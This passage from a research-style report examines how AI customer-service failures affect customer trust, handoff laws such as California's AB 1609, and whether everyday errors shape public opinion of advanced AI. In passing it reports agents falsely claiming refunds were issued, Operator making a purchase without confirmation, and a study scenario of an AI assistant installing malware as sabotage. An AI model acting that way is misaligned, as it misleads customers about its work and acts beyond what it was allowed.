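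Software vendors' pricing can also affect handoffs. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This gives companies one less reason to avoid handoffs, because they no longer pay for both the agent and the employee. But the vendor earns nothing from those conversations, so a buyer should set the handoff conditions itself.

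### Rules on reaching a person

California has gone further than most places in giving customers access to a person. Since 1 January 2026, food delivery platforms there have had to refund customers to their original method of payment and provide a person when automation can't solve the problem (Contact Center Pipeline, *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*).

A broader law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 (Lee, *Customer Service Wait Times*, 2026). The law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, then try in good faith either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After the customer reaches someone,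 the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits under an hour in total.

The 15-minute duty is weaker than it sounds. The law lets a company offer an appointment tomorrow, even to a traveller whose flight leaves tonight. A company that follows reasonable commercial standards designed to meet the law is treated as acting in good faith. The time limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Hospitals and credit-reporting agencies are among those exempt. The law also defines services as paid ones, so it might not help a Californian with Daniel Fisk Bennett's problem on a free Facebook page. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law gives customers no right to sue.

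Some of this leniency is a response to objections to earlier drafts, which required companies to connect customers to a person within five minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft covered even free services and limited total time on hold to ten minutes. Companies would have had to employ enough staff for their busiest moments or face penalties. The appointment option largely solves the staffing problem, but it is worse for customers who need help urgently.

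New York City proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026, which was still a proposal in November. The rule would require businesses to disclose that a system is automated, offer a person and avoid sending customers round in circles, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. A business with no approved route to a person would have to prove that it was not acting deceptively and unconscionably, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*.

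The proposal would also make businesses count the conversations they resolve without a transfer and the conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Repeat contacts are a useful sign that the first answer failed, though they miss customers who give up. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person fixed the problem. A company can track this by recording whether the customer eventually received the refund or correction.

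The United States had no equivalent national rule by May 2026, when the Keep Call Centers in America Act was still before Congress. The bill would make businesses disclose where their service staff are, according to Contact Center Pipeline. In the European Union, traders have to offer ordinary contact channels such as a telephone number, but the legal blog Inside Privacy notes that consumers have no general right to demand a person when a chatbot answers. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission planned to propose in the third quarter of 2026, could create that right.

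## How customers react when an agent fails them

California's law gives customers a way out of a conversation that has gone wrong, but it doesn't determine what they do next. Suppose the shop's agent confirms a new address and the desk lamp still goes to the old one. The customer may stop trusting the agent but use it again next week because it's the quickest way to track a parcel. They may refuse to use it again but still buy from the shop, or they may switch to another shop. Trust, repeat use and loyalty don't always change together, so a company has to measure each separately.

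### Wrong advice from a shopping assistant

In August 2026, Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published an experiment on incorrect shopping advice in the Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research. They began by interviewing 25 consumers in 15 European countries, all of whom said they had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online (Nordqvist, 2026, *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*).

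The main experiment had 590 English-speaking participants from the same countries. Each read a brief shopping scenario, and the AI assistant's product recommendation was correct for some participants and false for others. Some also saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent. Participants then rated how far the service had violated their expectations. The average was 4.48 for the false recommendation and 2.18 for the accurate one, which is a large effect statistically.

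That finding is also unsurprising, since anyone who notices a wrong answer will probably say that the service fell short. The results on trust are more informative. The more let down participants felt, the more sceptical they became, the less competent they thought the assistant was and the more they adjusted their trust in it. Participants who adjusted their trust more had weaker intentions to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and were more likely to criticise it to others.

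After the researchers adjusted for trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on what participants intended to do. This pattern, called mediation, suggests that an error puts customers off mainly by lowering their trust. A customer who still finds the assistant dependable after one mistake may keep using it. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how much each participant trusted the assistant. Someone who disliked AI from the start might report both less trust and less interest in using the assistant, which would produce some of the same pattern.

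The experiment measured intentions, not purchases, and its participants were volunteers who signed up online, so the results don't show how many sales a shop would lose after a wrong answer. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) gives a figure closer to real behaviour, reporting that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. However, rejecting a suggestion is different from giving up on the assistant, and people reject plenty of good suggestions too.

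### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

The best-known evidence that people abandon machines after seeing them err comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which predates today's chatbots. Its five studies had 2,367 participants, who could earn money for accurate forecasts. In three studies, participants used business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

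A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see how the model's forecasts turned out, how a human's turned out, both, or neither. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was a stranger. Participants who saw results saw 10 or 15 in a row. All participants then chose whether the model's future forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

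The human forecasters did worse than the model in every study, with errors 15% to 29% larger on the student task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This included those who had also seen the human forecasters' results, 83% of whom had seen the model do better.

The researchers also asked participants how much confidence they had in each forecaster, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster's results with people who had seen only the results of the one they were rating.

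| Task and human forecaster | Model: before → after | Human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Students, participant | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Airlines, participant | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| Airlines, participant (larger repeat) | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
| Students, stranger | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

The last row is closest to customer service, where the alternative to the agent is an employee the customer doesn't know. Confidence fell by 0.44 in the model and 0.32 in the stranger, a much smaller gap than when participants judged themselves on the same task. People may be harsher on machines than on other people, but part of the effect seems to come from being lenient with themselves.

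Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a direct replication of the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect among people who saw the model win was statistically significant in the larger study but not in the smaller one.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this work. In its six experiments, lay people moved their own estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Both sets of findings can be right if people start out favouring the machine and lose that preference once they see its mistakes. Consistent with this, in all four rows of the table, participants who hadn't seen any results were more confident in the model than in the human.

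A shop's agent may not start with the same initial trust. In a survey by Parloa (2026), which sells AI service agents, 30.4% of US respondents said they had no trust at all in AI to handle complex service requests. Service also differs from forecasting because nearly every forecast is slightly wrong, while a customer tracking a parcel usually either gets the right answer or doesn't. A wrong refund also costs someone money.

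### Errors that customers don't notice

An error can lower a customer's trust only if the customer finds out about it. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, describes five 2026 experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People given confident but wrong AI advice answered correctly about a third as often and were more than twice as sure they were right. Few people remember such details, so participants had little chance of catching the mistakes.

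Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries. The summaries made people more willing to buy, although the chatbots had changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases in the researchers' tests.

When an agent falsely reports that it has issued a refund, the customer may give the chat a high rating before discovering that the money never arrived. A company that wants to measure how failures affect trust should therefore survey customers again after the refund was due and compare their answers with its payment records.

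### Blaming the agent or the company

Customers who feel let down may blame the agent, the company, or both. Saenger, Kuchmaner and Bateman (2024) found in *Betrayed by AI* that consumers can feel betrayed by a virtual assistant, which makes them feel less close to it. This doesn't show that they excuse the company behind it.

Most customers don't seem to blame the employee who takes over when an AI agent fails. In Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026), 85.4% of respondents said they were forgiving towards the human representative after automation failed, because they had expected it to fail. This result doesn't show whether they blamed the software or the company that deployed it.

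Whom customers blame affects what a company should do. Replacing a poor agent might satisfy customers who think the agent was incompetent, but it would do little for those who think the company is using AI to avoid paying staff. Isabelle Zdatny of Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, says customers can tell when a company uses AI to cut costs instead of solving problems. But the survey she was discussing measured customers' worries and experiences, not whom they blamed.

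An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would show all participants the same refused refund, attribute the refusal to an AI agent's mistake, an employee's mistake or the company's policy, and ask how responsible each party was. They would then need to offer participants a real purchase from the same company, because people can assign blame on a questionnaire without giving anything up.

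### What customers tell survey firms

Surveys cover far more people than the experiments, but most of the widely quoted ones come from firms that sell to customer-service departments. Gartner sells research and advice, and Qualtrics sells measurement software and AI agents. Parloa has the most direct interest in the result, because a company that thinks its current automation is driving customers away might buy Parloa's instead.

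Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March. 27% said they would be willing to use a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. The firm's release paraphrases the question and doesn't list the possible answers, so the other 73% may include people who were unsure. It is also unclear whether respondents were recalling a bad experience or imagining one.

If customers behaved as they say they would, small differences in an agent's failure rate would add up over repeated conversations. Suppose an agent fails at random in one conversation out of ten, and 27% of customers return after a failure. After ten conversations each, about 47% of customers would still use the agent. If it failed in one conversation out of 50, about 86% would. Gartner calls this a "leaky bucket" and advises companies to automate only the requests that an agent reliably resolves.

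Data on actual chatbot use only weakly support this idea. According to Gartner, the share of customers using company chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022. New users may be replacing those who leave, or fewer people may leave than say they would. In the 2026 survey, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, while only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences, but its wording suggests that some of these customers may not have had a chatbot to use.

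In Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*, nearly one in five users of AI customer service saw no benefit from it. Respondents were asked what they had gained, and the answers shown include convenience, saved time, useful information and no benefit. The "no benefit" share was 13 percentage points higher for customer service than for the average AI task, which implies an average of about 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people often contact customer service when something has already gone wrong.

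Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty*, which also reports Qualtrics data, says 35% of people worldwide report that AI customer support solves their problem. A company that counted every customer who saw some benefit as a success would report a much higher success rate than one that counted only solved problems.

Surveys about leaving a company mostly ask about bad service of any kind, which could come from an employee, a phone menu or a late delivery. They also mix what customers say they would do with what they say they have done, which helps explain why the results vary. One of the largest figures comes from Verint, another software vendor, reported in SalesTechStar's *New Verint Survey Reveals Rising Customer Service Expectations*.

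| Survey | People asked | Result | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verint, in SalesTechStar | 5,000 US consumers | 79% would switch after one bad experience | Intention |
| Qualtrics | More than 20,000 in 14 countries | 47% of bad experiences led to lower spending | Reported behaviour |
| Parloa | 1,001 US adults | 34.9% switched brands after a bad interaction | Reported behaviour |

The share who say they would leave is more than twice the share who say they did. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so this ratio doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. Still, a company that expected to lose 79% of its customers after one mistake would almost certainly be greatly overestimating the loss. Cutting spending, as in the Qualtrics figure, is also milder than leaving.

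Parloa's figures need particular care because they differ between two of its publications. Its report page gives 44.1% as the share of people who cancelled a subscription on the spot, but its press release gives 32% for "rage-quitting" one. On the report page, 60.1% of people would repeat themselves only once for a bot before giving up, while in the press release the same 60.1% would do so at most twice. The research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online and did not weight the answers to match the US population.

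Some of the questions also steer people towards an answer. In one, respondents chose between faster automated help and waiting for "a human who can fully resolve your issue". About two thirds chose to wait, but the wording of that option guaranteed that the human would succeed. Another question, on whether service channels "impact how you view a company", had several answers that began with "Yes".

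Many unhappy customers never complain, so complaints alone can't show how many customers an agent has failed. In the Qualtrics report, 29% of people sent feedback directly to the company after a bad experience, 42% told a friend or relative, and 30% told no one. The share who told no one has risen by about nine points since 2021. A company whose agent draws few complaints should therefore check repeat purchases and cancellations before concluding that customers are content.

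### Comparing agents with employees

Employees also misread requests and make wrong promises, so the fair question is whether customers react worse to an AI agent than to a person handling the same request. Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026) comes closest to making this comparison. In its survey, 7,001 consumers in seven countries rated their most recent service interactions with human and AI agents.

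| | AI agents | All channels |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 4.41 | 4.36 |
| Understanding | 4.08 | 4.16 |

Average ratings for understanding differed by 0.08 points between AI and human agents. When an agent of either kind failed to resolve the problem, the average rating fell from 4.44 to 2.78, a drop of 1.66 points. On these figures, getting a solution mattered about 20 times as much to customers as whether they dealt with an AI. That ratio is rough, since someone who leaves without a refund may mark down everything about the conversation.

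Qualtrics also suggests that a poor experience may do more harm when it comes from an AI, because friendliness without understanding feels hollow. The published scores don't show whether this is true, because the report combines unresolved AI conversations with unresolved human ones.

The bigger problem is that agents and employees rarely get the same requests. Companies tend to automate simple questions and send difficult ones to staff. This can make an agent look better than employees even if it is worse at everything, as these invented figures show:

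| | Simple requests resolved | Difficult requests resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85% |
| Employees | 285 of 300 (95%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 77.5% |

The opposite bias is also possible. Employees who take over from an agent meet customers who are already annoyed, while customers who solved their problem on the website never reach an agent or an employee. A company can avoid both biases by randomly assigning similar requests to an agent or an employee, then checking which requests each resolved and whether the customer came back.

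*How many customers is your CX system costing you?* (Hilfrank, 2026) reports a much worse result for existing bots. Parloa sent its own AI agents to 10,000 company websites, where the chatbots met the need in 9% of cases. This is a vendor's test of systems it hopes to replace, and the article doesn't describe the requests, explain how Parloa judged success, or compare the chatbots with human employees. If the testers lacked the account details they needed, for example, employees would have turned many of them away too.

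Customers might trust and prefer human staff even if an agent made half as many mistakes on the same tasks. In the forecasting experiments, many participants bet on the human even though the model predicted the same outcomes more accurately.

### What restores trust

After a failure, a company can apologise, explain what happened, correct the mistake or pass the customer to a person. The consumers Abbas and colleagues interviewed generally cared less about apologies and broad explanations than about changes that would stop the error from happening again. The interviews are useful evidence of what people want, but Nordqvist points out that the researchers didn't compare these remedies in an experiment.

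The experiment tested a transparency notice only as part of the original scenario, not as a response to the error. The randomly assigned notice made no significant difference to how strongly a wrong answer violated expectations. Participants who felt the system was more transparent did react differently, but they gave that opinion after reading the scenario, so their reaction to the answer may have influenced it. An "AI assistant" label may be legally necessary, but a shop shouldn't expect it to make customers react less strongly to a wrong price.

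Explanations may work better if they are specific. *Why should I trust you?* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2024) examined how the format of an AI service's explanation affects consumers' behaviour. It looked at explanations in general, though, and explaining a failure is harder. "The warehouse had already packed your shoes" gives the customer a reason they can check, but it won't help if the agent should have changed the address an hour earlier.

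Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A shop could let customers edit the address on the screen before the agent submits it, which might make them more willing to accept an agent they know is imperfect. The research concerned forecasts rather than customer service, but the idea is worth trying because it would also catch some mistakes.

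In the Gartner survey, 87% of customers said that access to a human agent is essential when companies use generative AI in service. In Parloa's survey, 85.4% forgive the human representative, which suggests that an employee can take over without facing much of the customer's anger. But customers who forgive the employee may still distrust the AI agent, and they can stay with the company while asking for a person every time. In Hilfrank's account of the website tests, only 10% of requests for a transfer succeeded, so many customers may never reach an employee.

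Correcting the mistake is probably the most valuable remedy, because it also removes the harm. In the toilet-paper case, the company could send the customer the right price, but it couldn't undo its agent's confirmation of the wrong one. Correcting a mistake before the customer notices may be even better, as long as the company tells them what it changed.

### Repeated failures

The shopping experiment involved one wrong recommendation, and participants answered questions immediately afterwards. The forecasting studies are better evidence about repeated errors because people saw 10 or 15 results, but they saw them all in one sitting. None of these studies can show whether an angry customer will use the agent again a month later, or how long the effect of an apology lasts.

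The timing of errors may affect customers' trust, as well as their frequency. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) wrote that little was known about how the timing and severity of AI errors affect trust, so they studied how 364 people reacted to AI mistakes in military security and on social media. A failure on a customer's first contact may damage trust more than the same failure after 20 good conversations, or it may damage trust less because the customer has not yet come to depend on the agent.

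The pattern of failures also determines how many customers ever see one. Suppose each customer of the two agents that complete 80% of address changes makes ten changes over the years, always of the same kind. The steady agent fails only on foreign addresses, so 20% of its customers see a failure, and they see one every time. With the erratic agent, about 89% of customers see at least one. If one bad experience is enough to put people off, the erratic agent will lose far more customers at the same accuracy. If people forgive one mistake but not several in a row, the difference will be smaller, and the steady agent's customers with foreign addresses will be the first to leave.

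A company can use its records to find out which is true of its own customers. It can follow people for several months after a failure and compare them with similar customers whose requests succeeded, measuring separately what they say about the agent, whether they use it again and whether they keep buying. It can also assign remedies at random, such as a corrected order with an apology for some customers and the same correction with a call from an employee for others. The comparison should include customers whose failures show up only in the database, because they may be the ones who left without complaining.

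## Whether everyday errors change opinion of advanced AI

A customer can give up on one shop's agent without changing their mind about AI in general. The CMA's warning that badly run agents could undermine trust in AI assumes that many people will do both. A larger version of the claim is that wrong refunds and lost parcels will affect what the public thinks about advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's strongest models. Four things have to happen for that to be true:

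1. People notice an agent's failures, or hear about them.
2. They hold those failures against other AI systems.
3. They draw a conclusion about the risks of advanced AI.
4. That conclusion changes which laws or politicians they support.

Experiments provide good evidence that people generalise from one AI system to others. The evidence is much thinner for the other steps by which everyday errors might change opinion of advanced AI.

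### Which failures people notice

Most failures go unnoticed. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (2026) classifies 79% of failed conversations as invisible failures, 9% as mixed and about 12% as visible.

A customer can easily see that a chatbot is repeating itself or writing a rude poem, but not that it has reported a refund it never made. The failures people talk about therefore make AI look clumsy more often than dangerous.

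People can also learn about errors second-hand. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked them why in *Why don't people use chatbots?* Distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a reason for 76% and a major reason for 45%, though lack of interest and worries about personal information were even more common reasons. Some of those who distrusted chatbots' accuracy may have tried one and given up, but others must have formed their opinion from news stories, friends or other kinds of AI.

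### From one system to AI in general

Judging other AI systems by the failure of one is called transference. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on it, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants. In a typical experiment, everyone read about the same mistake, but half were told that an algorithm had made it and half that a person had. In one case, based on a real news story, Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32.

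Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm or a different person was to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

| Participants | Mistake | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online participants | Cut in home care | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | Wrong welfare payments | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
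| 202 people trained or working in technology | False accusation of fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online participants | Wrong unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 200 online participants | Mishandled consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about an algorithm would expect more errors about 60% of the time when d is 0.35 and about 68% of the time when d is 0.65. These effects are small to medium, but they appeared consistently, even among technology specialists. The experiment in the last row is the closest to customer service because its algorithm read and sorted complaints about banks and lenders.

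Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans. When they told participants that different contractors had trained the algorithms, which had little in common, the average rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, no longer significantly different from the rating for another person.

Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants rated a second algorithm 5.39 if it worked alone and 4.30 if it helped a person make the final decision. This is weaker evidence about transference than it looks, because participants could reasonably expect fewer mistakes from a system that a person checks, whatever they had read about the first algorithm.

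Another limitation of the experiments is that everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so there was no baseline group. The results show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the story changed their expectations.

Transference is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies use separately built systems, which are unlikely to resemble each other, but customer-service agents at two shops may run on the same language model. If they do, a customer who sees one invent a returns policy has some reason to be careful with the other, unless a broken database at the first shop caused the error.

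*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings, in which people again generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. The researchers' explanation is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This differs from Longoni and colleagues' explanation, though both could be partly true. If the newer explanation is right, a company might limit the damage by showing that it has fixed the fault, whereas Longoni and colleagues' account suggests it would do better to explain how its system differs from others.

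*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined deliberate wrongdoing instead of errors. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that either did its job normally or installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave immorally.

| Group rated | After normal behaviour | After sabotage |
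|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The top two rows come from an experiment with 720 people, in which the difference between chatbots and human assistants could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 people, sabotage by one AI clearly lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, while sabotage by one person did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Even after the sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally.

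All these experiments measured opinions immediately after participants read a short text. Longoni and colleagues expect transference to apply to customer-service chatbots, but didn't test them. They also asked about a second system doing the same kind of work. A person who expects another shop's agent to lose parcels may have no view on whether a much more capable system could escape human control.

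### Two opposite conclusions about risk

Someone who does think about advanced AI after an agent fails to find their parcel could conclude that fears of powerful AI are hype. They could also draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody should trust AI with anything important.

Several critics have dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, usually because they consider it speculative and a distraction from present harms, rather than because chatbots make errors. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk", and a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. The customer with the missing parcel makes a simpler argument, that a technology this incompetent can't be a threat.

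In his essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he was less worried in the short term about superintelligent machines than about mediocre, unreliable AI that is widely used and has access to the outside world. On this view, AI can be dangerous because it is incompetent, and the danger grows as companies give it more to do.

Marcus's position also shows that a person can believe both that superintelligence is a long way off and that today's AI shouldn't run a hospital. The two conclusions conflict only over whether an AI's mistakes should make people more or less worried about more powerful systems.

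Research on other technologies suggests that a small failure worries people more when the technology is unfamiliar. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but led to much stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power. By contrast, a train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people think they understand the risk.

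By this reasoning, a lost parcel is a weak signal, because shoppers have known bad customer service for decades and don't dread it. An unexpected action by an agent, such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking, is closer to the kind of accident Slovic had in mind. But he was writing about hazards such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, so applying his argument to chatbots is a guess.

None of the experiments on transference separates the two conclusions. One that did could show some participants a failed support conversation, others a successful one and others nothing, then ask all of them the same three questions:

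| Question | "It's hype" predicts | "Don't trust it" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI be in ten years? | Less capable | Little change |
| How likely is AI to cause a disaster? | Less likely | More likely |
| Should the government restrict it? | Less support | More support |

The researchers would also need to look at individual changes as well as averages. If 30% of participants became one point more worried and another 30% became one point less worried, the average wouldn't move, and the failure would seem to have had no effect. Asking the same people before and after the failure would show both changes.

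In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, the gap between algorithms and people was larger among participants who were uncomfortable with new technology, and wasn't statistically significant among those most comfortable with it. Bad service may therefore confirm the opinions of people who already distrust AI without changing many other people's minds.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

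Everyday errors could also affect opinion by taking up attention. People who are annoyed by chatbots may have less concern left for distant dangers.

The best evidence on whether one worry about AI displaces another comes from a study of the reverse question, whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

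Those headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people became slightly more likely to think AI could cause such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

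The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as support for its general argument that one worry about AI rarely displaces another. It adds that Hoes had dismissively called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom", so any bias of hers would have favoured the opposite finding.

The article's reported tests cover only the effect of catastrophe headlines, though it would be reasonable to expect the same in the other direction. The immediate harms in the study were also serious, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, whereas an annoying chatbot might make people laugh at AI instead of worrying about it.

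Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms and thought AI was less capable of causing it, but they expected the impact to be about as great. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

### What a support bot can reveal about the strongest models

A company chooses a model for its customer-service agent partly on price, and may choose a small or old one because most questions are simple. The agent may also have few permissions and poor data. Some of the strangest behaviour doesn't come from a language model at all. For example, Woolworths indicated that Olive's remarks about its mother came from an old script.

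Meanwhile, the strongest models are solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic version of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

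The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the two differ only in that some of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Those minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate the determinant of a very large grid quickly. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

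A failed parcel lookup is very weak evidence against abilities like these. Suppose someone thinks the strongest models are equally likely to be good or bad at office work. A shop's agent that runs on a cheap model with an unreliable order database might fail 30% of the time if the strongest models are good at such work, and 32% of the time if they are bad at it. After seeing one failure, the person should raise the probability that the strongest models are bad at it from 50% to only about 52%.

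If the shop instead used one of the strongest models, with accurate data and every tool it needed, the failure rates might be 5% and 30%. One failure should then raise that belief to about 86%. The figures are invented, but they show why customers need to know what the agent runs on before drawing a conclusion from its mistakes, and they almost never know this.

The proofs are equally weak evidence that an agent would be reliable, because a model can discard its failed proofs, which a shop can't do with a wrong refund. Controlled tests such as Sierra's banking tasks, where the model and its tools are known, show what strong models get wrong much better than anyone's experience with a shop's chatbot does. Even the best agent fails about half of those tasks.

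### What the errors reveal about companies

Errors in customer service are better evidence about the organisations that use AI than about advanced AI itself. The danger from a powerful system depends partly on whether its operators test it, limit what it can do, notice when it fails and stop it in time. Customer service is one of the few places where the public can see how well companies do these things.

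Some past failures are worrying. For example, Meta took more than six weeks to notice the Instagram breach, and OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without confirmation. A more capable system released with the same gaps could do more harm.

A toilet-paper company's standards are largely irrelevant to how an AI developer handles its most powerful models. The cases involving Meta and OpenAI are more informative because both companies develop advanced AI. But even these companies may take much more care with a system they consider dangerous than with a shopping assistant.

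News outlets also report failures more readily than successes, so although these cases prove that some companies release agents with serious gaps in their safeguards, they can't be used to estimate how many do.

So the customer with the missing parcel has learned almost nothing about how capable AI can become, though they may have learned something about how much care one company takes. This supports "don't trust it with anything important" more than "it's hype", if "it" means the company's whole system and not the technology.

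### What the polls show

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 50% a year before the survey, though the latest increase is small enough to be chance.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give more detail from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February:

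- 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.
- For its effect on them personally, the figures were 31% and 23%.
- 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.
- 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure.
- 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively.

An October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, also found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In the same poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections. Some people evidently use AI even though they think it is developing too fast.

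None of these questions mentions chatbot errors. The closest study is by the AI developer Anthropic, which in December 2025 invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about their hopes and concerns. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries.

Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of participants, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy and 21.9% for the loss of human autonomy, according to EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that about 16% worried about weaker critical thinking. One participant described losing many hours of work because the AI made things up.

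This is good evidence that people who use AI notice its errors and care about them, but weak evidence about the public, because the participants were Claude users who chose to be interviewed. Nearly three quarters of them didn't raise unreliability, and it was mentioned only about four percentage points more often than concerns about jobs. The concern was also about AI output in general, not customer service, and someone who worries that Claude will invent a source isn't necessarily worried about superintelligence.

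Anthropic got a different answer when it gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which ones worried them. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Regular users may see more errors than other people. But the same person can also answer differently in an open conversation than when choosing from a fixed list, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from experience with AI.

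### Other explanations for public concern

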